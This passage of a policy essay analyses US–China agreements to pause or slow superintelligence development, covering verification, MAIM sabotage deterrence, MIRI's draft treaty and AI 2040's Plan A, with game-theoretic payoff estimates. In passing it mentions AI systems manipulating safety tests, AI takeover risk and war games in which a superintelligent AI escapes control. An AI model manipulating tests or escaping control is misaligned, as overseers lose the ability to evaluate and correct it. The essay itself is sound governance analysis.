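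To respond quickly, a country must also be able to remove the limits from its own chips. If it can do this alone, it can also do it to cheat, but if it needs its rival's permission, it can't respond to that rival's breakout. Requiring a public unlocking procedure that takes both sides the same time might help, since neither could then get a head start with its declared chips. But chip controls can't ensure that a country will want to respond. In the 80% scenario, the leader would learn about a breakout immediately and still prefer not to race.

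### Whether checks can replace trust

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, rejects a deal with China because, he says, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could work without trust. She formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

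Wagman proposes that the two governments agree on early warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that cheating only has to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" for compliance to be the rational choice.

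In Coe and Vaynman's theory, good enough monitoring makes even a hostile government comply, which partly supports her view. Sacks is right that the US can't verify much in China today, but partly because neither country has agreed to inspections.

Gan's model shows why some trust is still necessary. Even after both countries have joined and paid for monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too. If it complies, it gets 1.0 only if inspectors catch the rival in time, and 0.6 otherwise.

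Gan's payoffs can be used to calculate how much trust that requires. More monitoring makes it safer to comply when a rival might cheat, but its cost makes joining less worthwhile. At the start of the pause, the level that best balances the two is about 0.038 findings a month. At that level, a country should join and comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 72% likely to comply. If monitoring cost half as much, less trust would be needed, and the threshold would fall to about 49%.

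Many of the warning signs would also be hard to monitor because they would appear inside laboratories. Satellite images can't show how much of a company's research its AI is doing. Wagman notes that if American companies had outside evaluators, Beijing still wouldn't know whether to believe them, and Washington would learn nothing about Chinese labs. Each government would have to admit inspectors it considers spies or rely on reports from evaluators its rival had chosen.

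Penalizing cheating is even harder. Anti-money-laundering rules work partly because a country that ignores them can lose access to foreign banks. If the United States or China broke a pause, the most credible penalty would be for the other to resume the AI race, but that threat deters a government only if it believes its rival would carry it out.

The pact would also have to specify whether a country pauses only when its own systems show the warning signs or when either country's do. Pausing only the country whose systems show the signs would let the follower catch up, while pausing both would preserve the leader's lead, so the two governments would again argue about who gains from a pause.

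## Whether force or sabotage can replace consent

Strong states might not need everyone's agreement to a pause if they could impose one. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called in TIME for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). He wanted a treaty first, with force used against countries outside it. A bolder view is that force could largely replace a treaty. The argument is that dangerous projects need large, visible facilities that other states can disable, and that the builders will stop because they believe those states would do so.

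### Small states and companies

The argument is strongest for a small state without nuclear weapons. It would have to import its chips, so suppliers would probably know about a large project, and a great power could disable the site without much fear of retaliation. The threat is less believable if another great power protects the state or has a stake in the facility. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of these sites as an increasingly strategic choice. Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to multi-gigawatt data centres, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. A country that attacked an American company's data centre in the Gulf would have to consider how the United States might respond.

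Coercion may not stop even a weak state from developing a technology. The United States and its partners have used sanctions, sabotage and the threat of strikes against Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet cyberattack of the late 2000s destroyed many Iranian centrifuges but only delayed the programme. In 2015 Iran accepted limits in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States left that deal in 2018. American forces struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and began another round of strikes on the country in February 2026. Force might work better against AI, because hardly any country can build its own advanced chips, whereas Iran can build its own centrifuges.

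A company is easier to stop than a state if the company's own government wants to stop it. That government can inspect the company's buildings, fine it or close it down without military force. But if the government supports the company's work, a foreign threat against the company is in effect a threat against the state. For the leading developers, that state is the United States or China.

Both countries keep most of their data centres at home, which the Modern War Institute says protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues more broadly that a nuclear-armed state can answer coercion over anything it considers important enough by raising the risk of nuclear war. He thinks that even a country with a vast technological lead would struggle to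 coerce North Korea. The first two steps of the argument may therefore hold against a great power while the third fails.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats can work even between great powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

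A rival would mainly threaten the AI project itself. It would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could go on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human involvement. This could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, and people could lose control of the result.

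*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the situation would be stable because attacking an AI project is much easier than defending one, and because each great power would rather take risks than be dominated. If rival governments understand this, none will try to gain sole control, since each would expect to fail. The paper also recommends that rivals discuss what they would find intolerable, agree on a ladder of responses, build data centres far from cities, and avoid hardening them against attack.

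MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the victim therefore doesn't have to know who sabotaged it.

The difference also weakens the threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. In the earlier example, a country gets 3 if both hold back and 4 if it secretly races alone. Suppose sabotage puts a racing country back at 3, minus whatever it spent on the project. If it spent 0.2, sabotage has to succeed at least 83% of the time to deter it. If it spent 1, sabotage has to succeed at least 50% of the time. To deter a country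 that thinks sabotage is less likely to succeed than that, rivals have to threaten something besides the project, which makes war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The state would have to spend money on defences, it might choose less dangerous research methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair case that sabotage can slow a race, but slowing a race falls well short of imposing a ban.

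### Seeing the project in time

States can only sabotage AI projects they know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a government counting a rival's chips could miss an advance in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and attack. More spying would help, but spies, like inspectors, may steal the technology they are sent to monitor.

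Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that rivals could add inspections later. The first point is true, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage make a race safer. Inspections are also hard to get through such threats. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to see. The threat would be credible without inspections only if ordinary espionage were already good enough.

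A recursion may also have no clear starting point. A company can hand over research to AI one task at a time, and no single step looks worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the power grid. But a blackout is easier to notice than the gradual automation of research. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a rival would learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line. For that to work, the rival would have to recognise the sabotage, which the attacker may be trying to prevent.

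MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see far more easily. But a state would then be threatening to attack facilities that also serve ordinary customers, before there was much evidence of danger.

### Hidden projects, rebuilt projects and escalation

A government that expects sabotage can prepare for it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggest that developers might move underground or spread their work across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, since frontier data centres are enormous and give off a lot of heat, and a country that stopped to protect them would fall behind. They are probably right for now, though a leader with time to spare can withstand the delay better than its rival.

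If projects did come to resist cyberattack and sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable. Some advice to Washington would make projects harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience and mutual restraint as part of an alternative to threats of preventive war. MAIM's threats, by contrast, work only while each side's projects stay vulnerable.

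Successful attacks might not achieve much either. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* models strikes on computing power and finds that even extensive ones would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence would delay it by at most three years. The victim could also take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading lab, which in some cases would cancel out most of the damage. In a few cases, the lab would end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

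A negotiated pause is also only a delay, and the one in Gan's main example is also three years long. But after agreeing to stop, countries could spend those years on shared safety research, whereas after bombing each other they would more likely spend them hiding and rebuilding.

Escalation is the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney point out that threats of sabotage can be deterred. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Beijing would have to weigh that risk before disabling an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with minor sabotage and give the other side chances to back down. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that small or secret attacks are harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish or may not think retaliation worthwhile, but he adds that such attacks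 probably do less damage. A great power would therefore mostly dare to make only the attacks that would delay its rival least.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will act against American projects, and if it acts, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays AI by six months or more. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that they affect each other, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight. Both governments have reason to plan for a 25% chance, but it is much too low to rely on in place of a treaty.

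### Accepting, agreeing or attacking

If a government has strong evidence that its rival could deploy superintelligence within two years, it can accept this, seek an agreement before deployment, or try to stop the rival by force.

Great powers don't always attack to prevent a rival's breakthrough. The United States had the means to strike first but let the Soviet Union acquire the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. An agreement would have to cover when the AI is safe enough to deploy and what its owner may use it for. The permitted uses could be harder to settle. Most governments would welcome new medicines and reject an AI built to spread one country's ideology, but physics research might produce both cheap energy and new weapons.

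In the earlier example, control of advanced AI is worth 100, and an open race is worth 56 to the leader and 24 to the follower. Suppose the leader is now about to deploy, and the follower is deciding whether to attack. If the leader deploys, there is a 20% chance that both countries are ruined. Otherwise, the leader keeps 90 and the follower gets 10. If the follower attacks, there is a 50% chance of a war as bad as ruin. Otherwise, the leader loses its advantage and the two return to the open race.

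| Follower's choice | Follower expects | Leader expects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept deployment | 8 | 72 |
| Attack the project | 12 | 28 |
| Agree on a 75–25 split without the danger | 25 | 75 |

Both countries do best with the agreement. If they can't reach one, the follower would rather attack than accept deployment, and would do so at any risk of war below two-thirds. If the follower's nuclear weapons protected it well enough to keep 25 instead of 10, accepting deployment would be worth 20, and the follower would attack only if the risk of war were below about 17%.

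A threat to attack is therefore most believable when the follower expects to lose almost everything, which is also when it will accept the greatest risk of war. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect their owners, the threat is weaker and the world is safer. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what superintelligence could do for its owner, because rival leaders who believe it may attack. He also thinks China may prefer to let the Americans develop superintelligence first and then copy them.

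The threat can still help bring about an agreement, because a leader that expects only 28 after an attack has more reason to settle. But it will settle only if it believes that stopping would keep it safe and that the follower would stop too. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but that an offer to slow down together would make it easier for Washington to accept limits. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and they describe its tools as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. Such an arrangement would in effect be a treaty, which each power would have to prefer to racing.

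### Who would carry out the threat

Force can replace consent only if some government is willing to use it. Suppose life under a treaty is worth 60 to each member, as in the earlier example of a worried and an unworried country. A small state outside the treaty starts building superintelligence, and the enforcer would lose 5 in money, casualties and damaged relations by disabling the project. Counting only the risk of extinction, a government that puts that risk at 2% expects to lose 1.2 by doing nothing, so it doesn't act, while one that puts the risk at 50% expects to lose 30 and does. Acting becomes worthwhile when a government puts the risk at just over 8%, or about 17% if the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed.

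Someone still has to persuade the enforcer that the danger is real, because a president who calls it a hoax won't start a war over it. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* finds that early attacks delay AI most, but convincing evidence of danger is likely to come late, which makes persuasion harder.

Having partners can also make each member less likely to act. Suppose every member puts the risk at 12.5%, so that each expects to lose 7.5 if nobody acts. Any of them would accept the loss of 5 from acting if it were the only one able to act. But each would rather another member did it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If the members are alike and decide separately, the chance that nobody acts is 44% with two members and 64% with ten. In this example, the larger coalition is less likely to act even though it has more money and aircraft.

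The members could solve this by deciding in advance who would act and how the others would share the cost. Each would have to consider its share worth paying and keep paying after the danger seemed to have passed. If the most powerful member always acted alone, its partners would have little reason to contribute, and its own voters might tire of the expense.

### Whom Article XII could bind

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement would allow members to use force under the treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, members could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. They would have to limit harm to civilians, explain their actions publicly, and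 stop once the project stopped.

The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It requires operations to be "necessary and proportionate" and bars members from using them to take territory or change a government. Members also promise not to retaliate against an operation that meets these conditions. The article on these operations applies to countries that never joined and to those that have left. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

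The article would make refusing to join less attractive to a small state, because staying out would not leave it free to build. But the state would have made no promise about retaliation, and the legal basis for attacking it is doubtful. The companion draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 covers responses to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. Mueller notes that international law may permit a strike against an imminent attack but usually forbids a preventive war.

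The promise not to retaliate would matter more between members. China, for example, would already have agreed not to treat it as a provocation if the United States disabled a project in a third country, which could stop a small operation from turning into a crisis between the two. However, the companion draft says only that members "may" act and that they must assist "or not impede" reasonable measures, so every member could still leave the burden of acting to others.

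Article XII could do much less about a violation by the United States or China. In MIRI's version, these two countries initially make up the Executive Council, which must be unanimous, so it could not find either country in breach without that country's own vote. The companion draft has a council of 15 that decides by majority, which removes the veto but doesn't make a nuclear power any safer to attack. If China struck an American data centre under Article XII, its protection from reprisals would depend on the United States keeping a promise in the same treaty that China had just accused it of breaking.

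The two powers could therefore use force to defend a pause against smaller states, but force could not replace an agreement between themselves. Without that agreement, even a ban imposed on smaller states might fail, because either power could protect a country the other threatened or replace chips the other destroyed.

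## Two detailed plans tested: MIRI's draft agreement and AI 2040's Plan A

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and has since revised it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, under which AI would keep advancing but superintelligence wouldn't arrive until 2040. Both plans start with a deal between the United States and China, so neither can work unless it meets the participation and compliance constraints for both countries.

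### What MIRI's agreement would stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prohibits AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Owners would also have to keep any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an unmonitored group of 16 would pass the lower limit in a week but need about two years to reach the upper one.

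Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same computation, so a cap alone would weaken every year. The agreement therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the ban.

Members could keep using today's models. The agreement would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that still refused to join could face economic sanctions and, eventually, the attacks that Article XII allows. MIRI wants almost every country to join because it estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

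MIRI acknowledges that under its draft agreement, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, companies and financial markets would lose money, and everyone would miss out on some useful AI.

### What Plan A would slow

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group thinks people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if nobody intervened.

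*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario year by year. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. All new training stops while the two countries declare their computing power and inspect each other's data centres. Within a year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Training restarts in 2030 at a controlled pace, and most of the world joins the deal. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable until 2040. They use the time and the expert AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

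Developers would have to publish how they train their models, though not the models themselves, and customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in many countries would then catch up with the leaders. The United States would get 35% of the world's computing power, China 20% and everyone else 45%.

Each power would also be able to disable the other's new data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, describes two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chips could stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Or China could build its new data centres in Canada and the United States in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the chips they had added under it, so they wouldn't restart the race with far more computing power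 than before.

### The same questions for both plans

| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, compared with racing** | Loses its lead and its chance of winning, but keeps today's AI | Loses its lead in methods, but keeps more computing power than China |
| **China, compared with racing** | Has no American superintelligence to fear, but must admit inspectors and stop advancing | Catches up in methods, but must open its research and accept less computing power |
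| **A third country** | Gets access to permitted AI, or sanctions and possibly attack if it refuses | Gets computing power, frontier AI and some of the wealth, but little say |
| **A leading company** | Can sell existing models but can't build better ones | Can build better models, but must help its rivals catch up |
| **Who is most tempted to break out** | A government that doubts the danger, increasingly as algorithms improve | Any country with expert-level AI, especially from 2035 to 2040 |
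| **What depends on consent** | The US–China core and its inspections | The US–China deal, shared research and the countries that host data centres |
| **What depends on force** | Stopping countries that refuse, and national laws that bind companies | Disabling data centres if the deal fails, and national laws that bind companies |

The values from the earlier stag hunt give a rough idea of how the two powers would compare these plans. Each country values a world it leads at 100, a world nobody dominates at 70, a world its rival leads at 40 and extinction at 0. If the country that is ahead has a 70% chance of winning the race, a race that ends safely is worth 82 to that country and 58 to its rival.

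Suppose MIRI's halt is worth 60, like the earlier treaty, and carries no risk while it lasts. Suppose Plan A is worth 70 if it ends safely. Plan A is more dangerous than a halt because AI keeps advancing. Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, estimates a 28% chance that AI takes over under the plan, compared with 75% in a race. Hamamoto notes that Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures. Suppose a less worried government lowers both estimates in the same proportion.

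With these values, the leader prefers Plan A to a race if it thinks a race carries at least a 21% risk of catastrophe, and prefers MIRI's halt to a race if it thinks the risk is at least 27%. The follower prefers either plan to a race at any level of risk. Plan A is therefore a little easier for the leader to accept, but above a risk of about 38%, both countries prefer the halt to Plan A.

That conclusion depends on the halt lasting. With Lifland's 75% risk, the halt is worth 60 to the leader, Plan A 50 and a race 20.5. If the halt has more than about a 24% chance of collapsing into a race, Plan A is better, assuming Lifland's 28% already allows for Plan A collapsing too. AI 2040 gives a similar reason for preferring Plan A. It says an indefinite shutdown might be better, but predicts that one would collapse within a decade or so, with less progress on safety by then than under Plan A.

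Plan A might not last either. According to Friedman, AI 2040 estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, and an equally fragile halt would have a 73% chance of failing within 20 years. MIRI's agreement might have to last for decades, so it would need to be much sturdier. It might be, since a fixed cap is simpler than repeatedly deciding which kinds of research are safe.

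### Third countries and companies

Third countries have more to gain from Plan A than from MIRI's draft agreement. Most of them have no chance of winning a race, so both plans would protect them from the winner, but Plan A would also give them a share of computing power and wealth, though the shares would be very unequal. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000. AI 2040 calls this a concession to political reality. The computing power set aside for other countries would also go mainly to nuclear powers and countries that already have data centres or chip factories.

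In *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes the other countries as observers who don't really vote. He says their participation isn't strictly necessary because they can't do much with AI alone. That is true of most countries but not of Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, which could hold out for better terms. Friedman makes the same point about Canada and Mongolia, which would have to agree to host buildings that a great power might one day seize. Kokotajlo answers that if one country refuses, another will accept in return for money and some influence over AI. That seems plausible for the host countries, but there is no substitute for the Dutch lithography machines.

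Neither plan needs the companies' consent if governments are willing to compel them, but the companies could lobby against either one. MIRI's agreement would hurt nearly every frontier developer, because all of them would have to stop building better models. Plan A would divide them, because a company in third place would get the leader's methods for free. The leader would lose its most valuable secrets and keep only its customers, staff and computing power.

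### When cheating would be most tempting

MIRI's draft agreement would stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, so a cheater would start far from superintelligence. The temptation to cheat would grow if researchers later found more efficient algorithms despite the ban, because a small hidden project could then achieve more. As in Gan's model, members would also have less time to respond to cheating if they kept making chips for their customers.

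Plan A has a more serious timing problem. Kokotajlo explains that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because it would have so much more computing power. By 2034 the world in the scenario has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, about 2,000 times ChinaTalk's estimate for the United States today. The pause from 2035 to 2040 would therefore come when a breakout could succeed fastest. In the authors' scenario of an unrestrained race, going from expert-level AI to superintelligence takes only a few months, with far fewer chips. Dickens's objection to waiting until AI reaches human level applies here too.

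The ability to disable data centres is meant to solve this. A country that broke out would soon lose most of the chips it needed. Kokotajlo adds that ending the deal would become more expensive every year as both economies came to rely on the new data centres. But the country that responded would expect to lose its own new data centres too. The threat deters only if each government believes its rival would accept an economic disaster to stop a training run that might be harmless.

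A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that radar can show when a country has launched missiles, while experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The United States or China could also threaten to disable data centres in an unrelated dispute. With the planned shares, the United States would have more computing power to lose, so China's threat might be more believable. Friedman adds that a government that feared losing its data centres might act first, perhaps because of a false alarm. Kokotajlo replies that seizing a building in Mongolia is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Virginia. He is right, but a country may also be more willing to seize the building.

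Destroying chips wouldn't undo everything either, because the United States couldn't take back methods that American companies had already published. If the deal then collapsed, China would restart the race knowing much more than it did in 2029. This is Powell's commitment problem again, since China could get the main benefit of the deal early and then have less to fear from leaving it. In the earlier example, the leader refused any pause that raised the follower's chance of winning from 30% to more than 55%. Whether shared research would raise China's chance that far depends on how much America's advantage in chips would help without an advantage in methods.

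The research could also undermine the limits on hardware. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that open publication would probably lead someone to an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that Plan A includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The first commenter preferred to restrict what researchers may publish, with Chinese and American officials working in each other's laboratories. But then both governments would know about such an algorithm, and each could run it secretly. MIRI's research ban would face the same difficulty if inspectors saw a breakthrough they were supposed to suppress.

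### Friedman's criticism and the replies

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A confuses a shared interest with an incentive-compatible bargain. Friedman argues that China would like the plan because it would get American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see them as containment.

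Kokotajlo's best reply is that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, but the deal would lock in its lead in computing power. If Americans still found the terms too generous, negotiators could change them.

Whether that works depends on how much of the prize there is to divide. In the earlier example, control of advanced AI is worth 100 and the leader wins 70% of races. If control follows computing power, Plan A gives the United States 35, China 20 and everyone else 45. With Lifland's estimates of the danger, the United States gets 25 from Plan A and 17.5 from a race, while China gets 14 from Plan A and 7.5 from a race, so both should accept.

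If the danger under Plan A stays in the same proportion to the danger of a race, the United States accepts the plan only if it thinks a race carries at least a 61% risk of catastrophe, and China only if it puts the risk at 44% or more. If the two powers kept everything for themselves, in the same ratio of 35 to 20, the American threshold would fall to 14% and China would accept at any risk. The share for everyone else therefore makes the plan much harder for the two powers to accept, but it also makes the plan attractive to other countries.

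In the earlier comparison, the leader needed to see only a 21% risk to accept Plan A. That comparison assumed a country mainly wanted to avoid living under its rival, while this one assumes it wants as much control as it can get. Friedman's criticism is much stronger against governments that want as much control as possible. Alexander argues that advanced AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone, which should make a smaller share easier to accept. But a government that expected to win a race safely would expect to get that wealth too.

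Kokotajlo also claims that Plan A is "kind of incentive-compatible for everyone, or almost everyone", even for people who don't worry about losing control of AI. Without a deal, one president or chief executive might use superintelligence to become a dictator, and frightened rivals might start a world war to prevent it. Nearly everyone would lose from either. The exceptions, he says, are the president and the heads of the leading companies, who might be tempted to race, though even they can't be sure of winning. The argument gives the public a good reason to want a deal, but it is weakest for these leaders, who would have to make one.

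### Would either government want it?

Plan A expects China to want a deal once it understands what superintelligence means. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory, which attributes disagreement to a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that comes with foreign inspectors, limits on their military and less power for the Communist Party.

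Kokotajlo concedes that China probably won't want a deal while it thinks time is on its side. He expects this to change if its leaders start to fear losing control of AI, or realise that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts the second reason. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A country that sees itself as rising may not think it needs such an invasive deal to survive. In a comment on the essay, Kokotajlo agreed that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, but said the United States would then have more.

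That reply shows that the two countries could swap reasons, but not that both would have enough reason at the same time. If a country joins because it fears losing the race, the one that is ahead will always be harder to convince. Kokotajlo himself guesses that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal, because its lead will make it think the situation is fine.

The scenario assumes, without testing it, that Washington would offer the deal. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the authors decided that America would make only good choices while every other country behaved as it naturally would, so they put a lot of work into whether China would accept. Friedman objects, rightly in America's case, that a scenario meant to test a policy can't stipulate the political change that the policy depends on.

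Friedman also thinks the plan assumes each country has the other's strengths. It assumes the American president can direct industry as China's government does, although private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. It also assumes China will be as open to outside auditors as America is, although the Party has spent decades avoiding outside limits on its power. MIRI's agreement would require less openness about research, because much of the research would stop. But it would still require China to admit inspectors and an American president to close down the most valuable part of a powerful industry.

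Plan A is also vague about how its members would settle disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid this kind of contest. Kokotajlo answers that even a loose arrangement would be better than today's race, and invites critics to propose a better procedure.

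MIRI's agreement has a clearer default than Plan A. If the United States and China disagree about raising the training limit, it stays where it is. In Plan A's example, the research seems to stay legal until both presidents agree to ban it, so the less worried country has the stronger position.

None of Plan A's authors thinks it is likely. Friedman says individual authors give it a 3–15% chance, and Hamamoto found the same range in the authors' comparison of possible plans. In that comparison, five authors gave a nearly unrestrained race a 25–50% chance and considered it the most likely outcome. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives a 5–20% chance to the broader "Plan A (or something like it)". MIRI gives no such odds but says the political will for its agreement doesn't exist yet.

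A plan can be worth recommending even if it probably won't be adopted, as Kokotajlo says in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But the low odds make it important to know which smaller steps would be worth taking if the full plan never happens.

### Starting with smaller steps

Friedman would start with narrow obligations and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. The United States and China could notify each other about certain projects, allow limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, and test models together for specific catastrophic abilities. They could also set up crisis hotlines and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States could relax some export controls in return for Chinese compliance. Outsiders would help settle disputes, any concession would be reversible, and a member would have to wait before its withdrawal took effect.

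These steps are much easier to make incentive-compatible, because each country gives up little by joining and gains little by cheating. But none of them limits how capable AI can become, and neither does the incident channel the two powers agreed to in September.

The gradual approach may also take too long. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, countries would have about two years to go from notifications to a limit on capability, and arms control rarely moves that fast. If progress takes decades, Friedman's approach looks much better, because every successful step would give each country some evidence about whether the other keeps its word.

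The two approaches are closer than they seem from the argument between them. MIRI's proposal includes a staged route from today's world to the full agreement. Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He suggests requiring the companies to use 80% of their computing power for serving customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take up about half. His rough guess is that this would slow progress by 25–50%. China would slow down too, because it copies so much American work.

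Such a rule would not require consent from anyone abroad. The United States would also give up less of its lead than under Plan A, because American companies could keep their methods secret. But the rule would only slow the race, and the government would have to overrule the companies winning it.

Washington and Beijing could each start tracking their own chips now, without trusting each other or agreeing on anything else. A small step like this would matter more than it seems to. Kokotajlo points out that if smugglers brought many of China's chips into the country, even the Chinese government may not know where they are. It then couldn't prove that it was complying, however much it wanted a deal.

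Preparation of this kind would matter most in a crisis. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments and companies as AI advances. Players representing the United States and China quite often agree to shut down their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent AI has escaped control. War games are weak evidence about what real leaders would do. Still, governments that already knew where the chips were, and had inspectors who knew how to check them, could carry out a sudden agreement much faster than governments starting from nothing.
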